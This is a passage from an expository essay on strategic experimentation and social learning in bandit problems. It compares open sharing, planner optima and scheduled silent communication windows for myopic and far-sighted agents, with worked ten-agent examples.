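# When Self-Interested Learners Should Share What They Find: Restricted Communication versus Open Sharing in Bandits and Markov Decision Processes

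## The problem: exploration that helps everyone and costs the one who explores

Strategic experimentation is the study of several decision-makers who face the same unknown options and can learn from one another's attempts. Examples include diners who read each other's restaurant reviews, drivers on a navigation app, and hospitals that compare treatments. Whoever tries something new bears the risk of a bad result, but everyone who hears about it learns from it, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to go first. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, trace the economic literature on this problem to a 1999 paper by Bolton and Harris. A newer literature, which they date to Kremer and colleagues in 2014, studies a platform that collects everyone's results, cannot give orders, and must decide what to tell its users.

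### Ten diners and many restaurants

The standard model is the multi-armed *bandit*, a repeated choice among options ("arms") whose rewards the learner discovers only by trying them.

Ten diners live in a town with far more restaurants than they will ever visit. Each restaurant has a fixed quality, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, so an untried restaurant has an average quality of 0.5. All ten already know one place of quality 0.6, and they will eat out on three more evenings. A diner *exploits* by going back to the best place they know and *explores* by trying a new one.

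A diner who tries the new place gives up 0.1 that evening, the difference between 0.6 and 0.5. The new place is better than 0.6 with probability 0.4, and when it is, the average improvement is 0.2. The trial therefore adds an average of 0.08 to every later evening of every diner who learns the result.

A *myopic* diner, who maximises only this evening's reward, never gives up the 0.1 to explore. A *far-sighted* diner, who maximises her total reward over all the remaining evenings, compares the 0.1 with what she expects to gain later. On the first evening, two more evenings remain, so the trial is worth 0.16 to her and she explores even if there are no other diners. On the second evening, only one more remains, so the trial is worth 0.08, which is less than 0.1, and she returns to the best place she has found.

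If all ten see the result, the same trial on the first evening is worth 1.6 to the group, but the explorer still collects only 0.16 of it. Economists call such information a public good because others can use it whether or not they helped produce it. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, describe their bandit game in these terms, since one agent's trial of an unknown option informs the whole group. Letting others give up reward to explore, then using what they find, is called *free-riding*.

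### Why only the best reward so far matters

A diner's choice tonight changes what she will know tomorrow. The natural model for choices with such effects is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which each action earns a reward and can also change the state in which the next choice is made. A driver's turn, for example, takes time and also determines the junction where the next turn comes. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) describes a bandit as the degenerate case, an MDP with a single state. This description fits the restaurants, which stay the same whoever visits them, but not the diner's knowledge, which changes as she tries them.

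Hu and Duan (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop Learning Through Decentralized Communication Mechanisms*, make that knowledge the state. Their model is the town above in general form: many agents, even more options, and for each option a fixed reward, which is an independent draw from one known distribution $F$ with mean $\mu$. An agent who exploits will always pick the best option she knows. An agent who explores has no ground for preferring one untried option to another. So everything she has learned about the options boils down to one number, the *best observed reward* $m$. For an agent on her own, with $T$ the last round, the value of standing at $m$ in round $t$ is

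$$U_t(m)=\max\{\,m+U_{t+1}(m),\ \ \mu+\mathbb{E}[U_{t+1}(\max(r,m))]\,\},$$

where the first term is exploiting, the second is exploring, and $r$ is the reward of the new option. The best policy is a cut-off $u_t$: explore if $m$ is below it, otherwise stay. The cut-off solves

$$u_t-\mu=(T-t)\int_{u_t}^{1}(1-F(r))\,dr.$$

The left side is what she gives up this round, and the right side is what she expects to gain over the remaining $T-t$ rounds. In the ten-diner example, the cut-offs are about 0.634 on the first evening, 0.586 on the second and 0.5 on the last, so a diner who knows a place worth 0.6 explores once and then stops. A myopic agent's cut-off is $\mu$ in every round.

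Because of this simplification, a report can change what a listener believes about the options worth choosing only if it raises her best observed reward. News of a bad restaurant doesn't help her, because thousands of others remain untried and the bad one gives no information about them.

It also rests on strong assumptions. Weitzman's 1979 model gives a more general rule for a searcher who opens boxes with unknown contents at a cost. Each box has a reservation value, roughly the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between opening the box and stopping. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) restates the rule as opening the box with the highest reservation value next, and stopping once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. If the boxes are alike, any order is optimal and one number again suffices, but if they differ, she has to keep track of which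 remain. If rewards are noisy, a single visit no longer reveals a restaurant's value, so agents need at least the number of trials and the average reward of every option, the statistics on which Banihashem and colleagues rely.

### Three benchmarks

Whether a way of sharing results is any good depends on what one compares it with. The measure is *welfare*, the expected total reward of all agents, and a *welfare gap* is the difference in it between two arrangements. Three arrangements serve as fixed points:

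- **No sharing.** Each agent learns from her own trials alone.
- **Open sharing.** Every result is visible to every agent at once, and agents choose freely.
- **Planner's optimum.** One party sees all results and dictates every choice. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) defines its social planner this way, as someone who chooses the agents' actions with access to the knowledge of all previous agents.

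Under open sharing, each diner's best choice depends on what the others do, so we look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only her own. Suppose one far-sighted diner explores on the first evening. A second still gains by exploring too, though less, because her find has to beat the other diner's as well as the 0.6. Exploring adds about 0.059 to each of two later evenings, or 0.117 in all, and she gives up 0.1 to do it. A third would add only 0.087, which is less than the 0.1 she would give up, so she waits. Setting aside equilibria in which diners choose at random, exactly two explore and eight wait.

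| Arrangement | Diners who explore on the first evening | Expected total over three evenings |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 10 | 18.6 |
| Open sharing | 2 | 20.6 |
| Planner's optimum | 10 | 23.2 |

Ten diners who went back to the known restaurant every evening would collect 18.0, and myopic diners do just that, with or without sharing.

Open sharing does better than silence in this town, because two results that everyone can use are worth more than ten that nobody can pass on. It still ends up 2.6 below what the planner achieves. The problem is that the eight who wait do better than the two who explore. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, describe a starker case of this problem, with two players who see each other's results. If the risky option is bad, the two together try it exactly as often as one player would alone.

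All ten diners explore when they can't share results, but the group benefits from what they find only if they do share. If each diner tried a restaurant privately on the first evening and the results were posted afterwards, the group would get almost exactly the planner's 23.2. But far-sighted diners who know the results will be posted will hold back and wait for others to explore.

### Two meanings of "centralised"

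The word "centralised" is confusing here because it can mean pooled information or central command. Hu and Duan use it for open sharing on platforms such as TripAdvisor and Waze, which gather everyone's latest results and show them to all users in real time, leaving each user to do as she likes. In the study of cooperating artificial agents, the word often means control by a planner. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that centralised control implies coordination on which action each agent selects, and that researchers therefore use it mostly where the agents share a goal.

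Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, gives a small example in which agents share everything they learn but never try the better option. They arrive one after another, and each chooses between two options with fixed rewards. Say they expect 0.6 from option A and 0.5 from option B. The first agent picks A, finds that it is worth 0.55, and tells everyone. Since 0.55 is still more than 0.5, every later agent also picks A, and nobody learns that B is worth 0.9. A planner would have had one agent try B so that later agents could benefit.

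### What a free rider saves

Restaurants have good and bad nights, and most mathematical work on bandits allows for this by making each reward a random draw around a fixed average. The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the reward lost compared with always taking the best option. If $\mu^*$ is the best option's average reward, regret after $T$ rounds is $T\mu^*$ minus the expected reward earned. The growth rate of regret matters because linear growth means that the learner keeps losing reward at the same rate forever, as Slivkins's agents do with option A.

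Letting each agent make several choices does not solve this problem. Banihashem and colleagues studied agents who arrive in turn, see the full history, and each control a short run of rounds, so they can benefit from their own early trials. Regret, averaged over the possible qualities of the options, still grows linearly for any fixed length of stay because, with positive probability, the better option has a few unlucky draws at the start and no agent finds it worth trying again. Agents who stay forever avoid this failure, since each could eventually find the best option alone, but they still prefer that others do the exploring.

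Even a learner who balances exploring and exploiting as well as possible must pay something. For two options with success-or-failure rewards whose averages differ by $\Delta$, Slivkins gives the bound that after some point regret is at least

$$\frac{\mu^*(1-\mu^*)}{\Delta}\,\log t .$$

With averages of 0.6 and 0.5, this floor rises by about 5.5 for every tenfold increase in time. The learner can never be sure that the option that looks worse is worse, so it has to keep checking it, though less and less often. The bound goes back to Lai and Robbins in 1985 and applies only to learners that meet a condition *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) calls "uniformly good". Such a learner's regret must grow more slowly than any power of time, whatever the options' averages are. The condition rules out strategies such as always picking the first option, which has zero regret whenever that option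 is best.

Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, asked how much of this loss an onlooker can avoid. They compared a *self-reliant* player, who uses only her own trials, with a free rider who watches her. The free rider's total regret can be $O(1)$, meaning it stays below a fixed number however long the two play, while the self-reliant player's regret keeps growing logarithmically.

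They prove this under either of two conditions. In one, the free rider sees both the choices and the rewards, and the self-reliant player tries every option at least $\gamma\ln t$ times on average by round $t$, with $\gamma$ above $2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best option and the runner-up. The free rider divides time into stretches, each twice as long as the last. At the start of stretch $j$ he checks that every option has about $\gamma j$ trials behind it, makes up any shortfall himself, and then commits to the option with the best average. His chance of committing to the wrong option falls like $2^{-\Delta^2\gamma j/2}$, while the stretch lasts $2^j$ rounds. When $\gamma$ exceeds $2/\Delta^2$, the chance of error shrinks faster than the stretches grow, so the losses add up to a finite sum.

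Under the alternative condition, he needs to see only her choices, and he copies whichever option she has picked most often. The condition requires that the probability of her actual losses (her realised regret) reaching any given fraction of the elapsed time $T$ falls faster than $1/T$. Precisely, for every $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that they reach $\varepsilon T$ must be $O(T^{-w})$ for some $w>1$. If her favourite is the wrong option, she must have picked a wrong option at least half the time and lost a good deal, which the condition makes rare enough for copying to work. UCB, a common learning rule that always picks the option with the highest plausible average given the trials so far, meets the condition for suitable settings.

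A player's low expected regret does not guarantee low regret for a free rider who sees only her actions. Jung and colleagues construct a player who occasionally spends a long stretch playing the option that looks worst. She does this so rarely that her expected regret remains logarithmic, yet a free rider who copies her favourite option suffers linear regret. He would avoid this if he could also see her rewards, provided that her ordinary play tries each option often enough.

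Diners may also have different tastes. One cares about decor and another about noise, so the best restaurant for the first may be wrong for the second. In the model with differing tastes, a free rider may have logarithmic regret unless he knows both the others' tastes and their rewards. If he knows both, his regret is again constant, provided that his own taste is a suitable mixture of theirs and they try every option often enough.

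All of this assumes that the self-reliant player does not notice the onlooker or try to become one. Jung and colleagues leave open what happens when everyone may switch roles. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026) give one answer in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*. They point out two equilibria that exist whenever sharing is voluntary, neither of which makes much use of the group. In one, everybody learns alone and shares nothing. In the other, a single agent explores and broadcasts while the rest free-ride.

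### What a designer may control

A designer who cannot command agents can still change what they know or what they earn. One way is to control who gets information from whom. Ilami and Heydari let the designer set the number of one-way links, each of which lets one agent see another's past choices. With ten agents, the designer can open anywhere from zero to ninety links.

A central platform can also influence agents by choosing what information to release. Slivkins describes a "principal", such as a review site, that sees every choice and its result and sends each newcomer a message. The principal has influence because it knows more than any single agent, and it would lose that influence by publishing everything.

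When exploration is a public good, paying explorers or charging free riders is an obvious and powerful way to encourage it. Hu and Duan leave payments out because, they argue, platforms like TripAdvisor and Waze would find them hard to run.

How well any of these works depends on whether agents can lie or keep quiet. Slivkins's principal observes results directly. Barnea and colleagues assume that agents report their own results and that others can verify these reports, for instance because the environment signs them, though an agent may still withhold a report. Reports that are free to send and that nobody can check are called *cheap talk*.

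The remaining option is to restrict when agents communicate. The designer can let everyone talk to everyone in certain rounds and block all communication in between. The platform can impose such a *silent window* at no cost, and it can raise welfare above that of open sharing when agents are myopic and the future is long enough.

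## Blocking communication for a while: agents who think one round ahead

Hu and Duan propose a rule that a review site could easily adopt. Before the first round, the site announces a list of rounds in which nobody can see anybody else's results. All results are public in the other rounds. Hu and Duan first analyze how this affects myopic agents. Far-sighted agents react differently to the same rule because they may keep good finds to themselves.

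### The set-up

$N$ agents choose among a much larger number of options. Each option has a fixed reward between 0 and 1, drawn from a known distribution $F$ with mean $\mu$. There are $T+1$ rounds, numbered from 0 to $T$. Unlike the ten diners, who all knew one good place, these agents have tried nothing at the start, and Hu and Duan set each agent's best observed reward to 0.

In each round, agents choose and collect their rewards, and then, if communication is open, each can tell the others everything she knows. Because talking comes after choosing, news from round 3 cannot affect anyone's choice before round 4.

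The designer chooses the silent windows to maximize welfare over all $T+1$ rounds, and she can predict how agents will react to any schedule. Window $m$ starts in round $T_m$ and lasts $\Delta_m$ rounds, with at least one open round before the next window.

A myopic agent's cut-off is $\mu$ whether or not communication is open. Once her best observed reward is above $\mu$, she returns to that option for good. Blocking communication changes only the best observed reward that she compares with $\mu$.

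Blocking communication therefore cannot make a myopic agent explore if she already knows of a better-than-average option, as the ten diners did. Nor would it help with Slivkins's agents, who all prefer option A before they communicate. The rule works on agents who start out ignorant, by keeping those who have not found a good option from learning about the good options others have found.

### How open sharing ends the search

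Suppose there are ten agents and rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\mu=0.5$. I calculated the figures for this example from Hu and Duan's formulas.

In round 0 all ten agents try something, since they know nothing. The chance that all ten land below 0.5 is one in 1,024. Otherwise at least one agent finds an option above 0.5, everyone hears about it, and from round 1 onwards all ten choose the best of the ten options. The best of ten such draws averages $10/11$, or about 0.909, but nobody looks further, however many rounds remain.

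For a general $F$, write $p=F(\mu)$ for the chance that a single trial disappoints. Under open sharing the search goes on for another round only if all $N$ agents have failed, which has probability $p^N$. Hu and Duan calculate the expected number of rounds spent exploring as

$$\frac{1-p^{N(T+1)}}{1-p^{N}}.$$

For the ten agents this is 1.001 rounds, however large $T$ is. With more agents trying at once, the search is even shorter, because one of them is more likely to find something above average, which stops everyone.

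### One silent round

Suppose the platform blocks communication in round 0 and opens it from round 1. Round 0 goes as before, with an average reward of 0.5. In round 1 each agent knows only her own result. Half of the agents have found an option above 0.5, and they stay with it and earn 0.75 on average. The other half try a new option and earn 0.5 on average. The average over all ten agents is 0.625, compared with 0.909 under open sharing, so blocking communication lowers the average reward in round 1 by 0.284.

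At the end of round 1 everyone posts. By then the ten agents have made about fifteen trials instead of ten, and the best option they know averages 0.9394. Under open sharing it averages 0.9095 (slightly above $10/11$, because the group tries again in the rare case where all ten trials failed). Every agent therefore earns 0.030 more than under open sharing in each round from 2 to $T$.

The loss of 0.28413 comes once and the gain of 0.02986 comes $T-1$ times, so the silent round is better than open sharing when $(T-1)\times 0.02986$ exceeds 0.28413, which means $T>10.5$. Open sharing is still slightly better at $T=10$, and the silent round is better from $T=11$ onward.

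### The general condition

The same reasoning works for any distribution and any length of silence. Let $H_i(r)$ be the chance that an agent who learns only from her own trials has a best observed reward of at most $r$ after $i$ rounds, for $r$ above $\mu$. With probability $p^i$ she has failed every time. Otherwise she stopped at her first success, which is a draw from the part of $F$ above $\mu$. So

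$$H_i(r)=p^i+(1-p^i)\,\frac{F(r)-p}{1-p}.$$

Under open sharing the whole group behaves like one agent whose every trial is the best of $N$ draws. Replacing $F$ by $F^N$ and $p$ by $p^N$ gives the group's counterpart,

$$K_i(r)=p^{Ni}+(1-p^{Ni})\,\frac{F(r)^N-p^N}{1-p^N}.$$

An agent whose best observed reward is $m$ expects to earn the larger of $m$ and $\mu$ in the next round. Averaged over $m$, this is 1 minus the integral, from $\mu$ to 1, of the chance that $m$ is at most $r$. Differences in expected reward are therefore differences between such integrals:

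$$x_i=\int_\mu^1\big(H_i(r)-K_i(r)\big)\,dr,\qquad y_i=\int_\mu^1\big(K_i(r)-H_i(r)^N\big)\,dr.$$

These are Hu and Duan's two quantities in a different notation. The loss $x_i$ is how much less an agent earns in the $i$-th round after a window opens than she would under open sharing, because she has only her own trials and not the group's best find. The gain $y_i$ is the extra she earns per round if $N$ agents search alone for $i$ rounds and then pool their results. The $N$-th power appears because the pooled best is at most $r$ only if all $N$ separate bests are. The gain $y_1$ is 0 because one round of separate trials followed by pooling is the same as open sharing.

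If the platform is silent in rounds 0 to $\Delta-1$, agents still choose in round $\Delta$ without any news, since they post only afterwards. They lose $x_1,\dots,x_\Delta$ in rounds 1 to $\Delta$ and gain $y_{\Delta+1}$ in each of the $T-\Delta$ rounds after that. The gain per agent over open sharing is

$$G(\Delta)=(T-\Delta)\,y_{\Delta+1}-\sum_{i=1}^{\Delta}x_i,$$

and some window makes it positive exactly when

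$$T>\min_{\Delta}\left\{\Delta+\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\Delta}x_i}{y_{\Delta+1}}\right\}.$$

Hu and Duan show that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient, even if the designer may use many windows. Each window adds its own term to welfare, so if the total gain is positive, at least one window's term is positive. Placing that window at the very start would leave more rounds in which to earn $y$, so that window alone would beat open sharing.

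The condition always holds if the future is long enough, but the length required depends a good deal on the number of agents and on $F$. With evenly spread rewards, the silent round is worthwhile from $T=6$ for two agents, from $T=11$ for ten and only from $T=112$ for a hundred. The best of a hundred draws is already worth 0.99, so further search can add at most 0.01 a round, while staying silent in round 1 loses about 0.37. A large group that starts with no information explores so much in its first round that a silent round can add little.

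Hu and Duan point out that silence is more attractive when the mean is low and the distribution is skewed, with many poor options and a few excellent ones. With open sharing, the group settles for a mediocre option because it only has to beat a low average. For example, if the density of rewards is proportional to $(1-r)^8$, the mean is 0.1, and ten agents gain from silence once $T$ reaches 5.

### When to be silent

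For a schedule with several windows, the welfare formula of Hu and Duan comes down to

$$V-V_{\text{open}}=N\sum_{m}p^{N T_m}\,G_m,$$

where $G_m$ is the single-window gain $G(\Delta_m)$ from above, computed with the $T-T_m$ rounds still to come in place of $T$.

The first window should start in round 0 because of the factor $p^{NT_m}$ in this formula. A window that starts in round $T_m$ matters only if nobody has found anything above $\mu$ by then, which is very unlikely if the earlier rounds were open. In the ten-agent example, waiting one round before blocking communication divides the gain by 1,024.

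One open round between two silent windows is enough. If somebody has found an option above $\mu$ by the end of that round, all agents use the best such option for good, and later silence makes no difference. Otherwise, the group is back where it started with fewer rounds left. If silence still helps, the designer should impose it at once, because a further open round would only give the group another joint trial of the kind that ends the search.

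Later windows matter mainly when rewards are so skewed that whole groups often fail. Hu and Duan computed the best schedule for $T=30$ and two beta distributions, which cover the range 0 to 1. With a mean reward of 0.024, the best schedule has a series of progressively shorter windows, since a later window has fewer rounds in which to make up for the reward it loses. With a mean of 0.33, it has fewer and shorter windows.

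### The algorithm and its guarantee

To choose a schedule, Hu and Duan suggest looking only at single windows that start in round 0. Their algorithm checks whether $T$ meets the condition above and returns open sharing if it doesn't. Otherwise it computes the gain for every $\Delta$ from 1 to $T-1$ and keeps the $\Delta$ with the largest gain. It reuses the sum of the $x_i$ from one $\Delta$ to the next, so the computation grows linearly with $T$.

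They prove that this single window achieves at least the fraction

$$\frac{1-p^{2N}}{1-p^{TN}}$$

of the gain that the best schedule with any number of windows would achieve. The proof is short. No later window can gain more than the best single window gains at the start. The second window also counts only if every agent has failed in at least two rounds, the third only if everyone has failed in at least four, and so on. The possible extra gain is therefore at most a geometric series in $p^{2N}$. For the ten agents the guarantee falls short of 1 by about one part in a million. But if nine options in ten are below the mean and there are only two agents, it drops to about 34 per cent.

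In such cases the designer can do better than the approximation. Hu and Duan call the exact problem NP-hard, which would mean that no known method solves it quickly for large $T$, and they give as grounds that the decisions are whole numbers and the objective is not convex. Many easy problems have both features, and this looks like one of them. Let $W(s)$ be the best gain per agent still available if the group reaches round $s$ with nothing found. Then

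$$W(s)=\max\Big\{0,\ \max_{\Delta}\Big[(T-s-\Delta)\,y_{\Delta+1}-\sum_{i=1}^{\Delta}x_i+p^{N(\Delta+1)}\,W(s+\Delta+1)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Working backwards from the last round takes about $T^2/2$ steps, or half a million for $T=1000$, which a laptop does in well under a second.

Hu and Duan also describe their algorithm as asymptotically optimal as $N$ grows. This is correct but weaker than it may sound, because in examples like the one above, the advantage of blocking communication disappears as $N$ grows with $T$ fixed, and the algorithm returns open sharing. In their simulations with 100 agents and beta distributions with means of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the gain over open sharing grows linearly with $T$ when $T$ is in the hundreds, and it is larger for lower means.

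More importantly, the guarantee compares one silence schedule with the best silence schedule. Hu and Duan call the latter the "social optimum" in their theorem, but they never compute what a planner who dictates every choice would achieve. One has to go back to the example for that.

### Fifty-one rounds

Let the ten agents play with $T=50$. The table gives the average reward per agent in each round and the total.

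| Arrangement | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Each later round | Total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sharing | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 45.98 |
| Silence in round 0 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.939 | 0.939 | 47.16 |
| Silence in rounds 0 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.948 | 47.32 |
| Planner: all explore for three rounds, then pool | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.968 | 47.95 |

Two silent rounds give the highest total. A third lowers it to 47.25, because by then seven or eight of the ten agents have settled and few are left to search. If the agents never communicate, the total is 37.75, far lower than with any of these.

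In the planner's row, three rounds of ten trials give thirty draws, the best of which averages $30/31$, so the total is $1.5+48\times 30/31 \approx 47.95$. Forcing exploration for two or four rounds gives slightly less. A planner who adapted to what the agents had found would do a little better, so the true optimum is somewhat above 47.95. Silence therefore recovers at most about two-thirds of what open sharing loses.

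A designer who controls only communication cannot achieve the rest. Silence keeps unlucky agents searching because they don't hear what others have found, but it doesn't keep the other agents from stopping too soon. In round 0 about half the agents find something worth more than 0.5 and stop, even if it is worth only 0.55. Over rounds 0 to 2 the silent group makes 17.5 trials on average, while the planner's group makes 30.

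Silence raises the total by about 3 per cent in this example, and even the planner in the table raises it by only about 4 per cent. Open sharing does fairly well, mainly because all ten people have to try something in round 0.

### What if rewards vary?

Hu and Duan's analysis assumes that an agent learns everything about an option from one visit, which is false when rewards are noisy. *Bandit Social Learning* studies myopic agents who arrive in turn, see the complete record and choose between two noisy options. Each agent may judge an option more or less favourably than its average reward so far, within a confidence range whose width depends on a parameter $\eta$. The paper proves that the probability of nearly everyone ending up with the worse option is at least of order $e^{-O(\eta)}$, however many agents arrive. If even a small fraction $q$ of the agents are optimists, who consistently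 judge options at the favourable end of their range, the group's regret is at most of order $T e^{-\Omega(\eta)}+\eta/q$, where $T$ is now the number of agents.

That suggests that open sharing does worse with noise, so blocking communication has more room to help. But these results are about two options, while Hu and Duan assume a great many. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) considers at least $\sqrt{T}$ options over $T$ rounds. A greedy rule, which always takes the option that currently looks best, does very well there if it is limited to a random subset of the options. Its regret grows at the best possible rate for success-or-failure rewards, and still grows more slowly than the number of rounds for more general rewards. *Bandit Social Learning* mentions a case of this kind in which the options' average rewards are spread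 evenly between 0 and 1, which is the ten-agent example with noise added.

This probably doesn't carry over in full to self-interested agents. If it did, the case for silence would be much weaker. A programmer can choose a greedy algorithm's starting options and have it sample each one, but myopic people stop looking as soon as one option seems better than the average untried one, and nobody has sampled the rest for them. So how noise would affect Hu and Duan's comparison is an open question. Their simulations include noise, but only a little, and only for far-sighted agents.

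### Would agents report honestly?

Hu and Duan's myopic agents are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, because they report after collecting the round's reward and don't care about the next one. The model breaks the tie in favour of honesty. But if writing a review takes two minutes, a strictly myopic agent won't write it, and then neither open sharing nor an open round after a silent window delivers any information. This problem affects both arrangements, though silence needs fewer reports. In the example, a single round of posting provides almost all the benefit.

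The tie also breaks against sharing if agents get in each other's way. The whole gain $y$ comes from ten agents all using the one best option, and Hu and Duan assume that they can do so without reducing each other's rewards. That is roughly right for a hiking trail or a piece of software, but not for a restaurant with five tables. An agent who has found such a restaurant has a reason to keep quiet if she cares at all about future rounds.

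In *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing*, Li and Duan (2025) study far-sighted players who compete for options such as radio channels. If more than one picks the same channel, one of them gets it at random and the others get nothing. The players do not talk to each other, so a planner has to ask them what they have seen, and they can gain by lying. The price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare that selfish players reach, has no upper limit in this game. Li and Duan prove that no mechanism based on information alone can bound it.

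Li, Duan and Shroff (2026), in *When Mobile Crowdsourcing Meets Queueing Systems*, find a similar problem with myopic agents, whom they assume are honest for the same reasons Hu and Duan give. Customers arrive one by one and choose between a reliable service and one with a queue. Whoever joins the queue reports its length, and the platform shows the latest report and its age. Exploring the queue tells later customers how long it is but also makes it longer, so selfish customers may explore too much as well as too little. Hiding information again leaves the price of anarchy unbounded, partly because customers can work out the state of the queue themselves. Payments between customers bring the price of anarchy below 2.

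These are worst-case results. An unbounded ratio means that some choice of parameters makes selfish behaviour arbitrarily bad, but losses may still be modest in most cases. Neither paper tests Hu and Duan's silent windows directly, but the two papers' results mean we cannot assume that a rule that works for uncrowded options will also work for crowded ones.

### Does the designer know enough?

The designer needs $F$ and $T$ to choose the window, and agents need to know $\mu$. Hu and Duan's analysis also covers options that fall into several known classes, where agents work through the class with the highest mean first. It doesn't cover the case where the designer is wrong about the distribution.

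Underestimating the length of the game, $T$, is safer than overestimating it. Suppose the designer of the ten-agent example expects $T=50$ and imposes two silent rounds. If the game lasts until $T=100$, three silent rounds would have been best, but two still gain 3.27 per agent out of a possible 3.38. If it ends at $T=12$, the agents are 0.12 worse off than under open sharing. A designer who is unsure how long people will stay on the platform should therefore lean toward a shorter window.

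Blocking communication also depends on agents not sharing their findings privately. In round 1 of the example, an agent who could see what the other nine had found would earn about 0.909 instead of 0.625, so every agent has a strong reason to ask the others. A hotel-review site can hide its reviews for a week, but it can't stop guests from talking to each other. If everyone learns everything this way, the group does no worse than under open sharing. Partial leaks are harder to assess, because they stop some agents from exploring without giving the whole group access to the best find.

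### Why not share everything and spread people out?

A more fundamental objection is that blocking communication addresses the wrong problem. If the trouble is that everyone picks the same option, one could let people keep sharing information and make them pick different options. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) makes this case with a small model. One of sixteen boxes contains a prize. Eight searchers each receive a clue that names the right box with probability 0.2, and each may open one box. The group succeeds if anyone opens the right one.

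If each searcher follows her own clue, the group succeeds with probability 0.832. If they pool their clues and all open the box that most clues name, the probability falls to 0.383, even though that box is more likely to be the right one than a box chosen from a single clue. Eight people who ignored the clues and opened eight different boxes would succeed half the time. A coordinator who sees all the clues and sends the searchers to the eight likeliest boxes achieves 0.859.

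Letting only some searchers follow the group's favourite does not help either. At least one searcher's own clue always points to the favourite already, so a searcher who switches to it adds nothing and gives up her own box. The first searcher to switch lowers the group's chance by 4.1 percentage points, and each further switch lowers it again.

Nakajima concludes that restricting communication is a second-best remedy because it preserves variety only by giving up the value of pooled information. Nakajima instead advises sharing the evidence and diversifying the actions.

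This is right about what is best, and the ten-agent example is consistent with it. The planner in that example diversifies the agents' actions and beats the best silent window by 0.63 per agent, but only because she decides what the agents do. A review site can't send a family to an untested restaurant when its front page shows a better one, and myopic agents who see all the results won't choose the untested one themselves.

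Nakajima also considers searchers who decide for themselves. If they share all clues and split the prize equally among those who find it, the group succeeds with probability 0.599. They spread out somewhat, since each gets less from a crowded box, but on average they open fewer than three different boxes. To reach the coordinator's 0.859, they need a different reward rule, which gives the prize to a searcher only if nobody else opened the right box. Then, in every equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random, the searchers together open the eight most likely boxes. This solution requires control over rewards, which Hu and Duan's designer lacks. Their agents also lack the mild incentive to spread out that a shared prize creates, because the best option is worth as much to each of ten people using it as to one person using it alone.

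The two models also differ in how long agents act. Nakajima's searchers act once, and all they lose by opening an unlikely box is the chance to open a better one. Hu and Duan's agents earn rewards every round, so sending someone to an untried option can reduce rewards now, but everybody benefits from the result for many rounds afterward. This makes pooling much more valuable in their model, as long as it comes late enough. It also explains why the gap between private search and consensus is so large in Nakajima's results, where the searchers never get a second round to use what they learned in the first. Nakajima also notes that the paradox is limited to settings with little evidence. If the number of clues pointing to the right box grows fast enough with the size of the problem, even consensus almost always succeeds.

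Private search works well only if the searchers' clues differ. In Nakajima's model, each searcher copies a common source with some probability. When everyone copies it, private search succeeds with probability 0.2, the same as one searcher alone. Once the copying probability exceeds about 0.79, searchers who pool their clues and split the prize do better than searchers who keep to themselves. This problem can't arise in Hu and Duan's model, because agents who explore pick at random among a huge number of untried options. Real visitors to a town, however, may all carry the same guidebook. If the ten agents of the example worked through the same list in the same order, together they would try only one new option per round. Whether the platform was silent or open, each would collect 37.75 over the fifty-one rounds, the same as an agent who never hears from anyone.

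## Blocking communication for a while: agents who plan ahead

Myopic agents have nothing to gain from hiding a result, since they don't care about later rounds. A far-sighted agent, who wants the highest total reward over all remaining rounds, may have a reason to hide one, because what she posts today affects what others find later, and she may want to use their findings. Hu and Duan keep the platform, options and rewards the same but make every agent far-sighted. Agents still cannot lie about a result, but they can withhold it. Open sharing made myopic agents stop searching too early, but far-sighted agents share almost nothing under it, and each searches too long on her own.

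### Why nobody posts a good find

Suppose the same ten agents have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 51 rounds, numbered 0 to 50. I worked out all the figures for this example from Hu and Duan's equations. If one agent finds an option worth 0.95 in round 0 and posts it, the other nine switch to it and stop searching, so she learns nothing more from them. If she doesn't post it, they keep searching, and she can move to the best option they find if they post their best finds near the end.

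Hiding the find gains her only about 0.04, in the final round. If she had posted it, the nine others would each have collected about 3.6 more over the game, or about 32 in total. She would get none of that, so she hides it.

Round 49 is the last useful round for posting, since news posted after round 50 comes too late for any choice. An agent loses nothing by posting then, because nobody will do any more searching that could benefit her. In any earlier round, an agent who thinks the others may post later does best to keep quiet until they do, so that they go on searching. If she thinks they will never post, she also loses nothing by keeping quiet. Hu and Duan conclude that it is an equilibrium for everyone to withhold every useful find until round $T-1$. The posts then help with only one of the fifty-one choices, even though the platform is open throughout.

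In round $T-1$ agents are indifferent between posting and not posting, so any probability of posting is consistent with equilibrium, and there are infinitely many equilibria, one for each combination of probabilities. Hu and Duan select the one in which everyone is certain to post, because everyone is best off there. They compare it only with equilibria in which agents post in round $T-1$ or not at all, and I will argue below that this restriction matters a great deal.

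### How long a lone agent searches

Since posts affect only the final choice, each agent searches almost as if she were alone, using the falling lone-agent cut-off from the first section. At the cut-off, she is indifferent between settling now and trying one more option before settling. She need only consider one trial because, if she is indifferent today and the trial fails, she will strictly prefer to stop tomorrow, with one round fewer to profit from a find. The shrinking number of rounds is also why the cut-off falls.

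With $k$ rounds left after the present one and evenly spread rewards, the cut-off $u$ solves

$$u-\tfrac12=\frac{k(1-u)^2}{2}.$$

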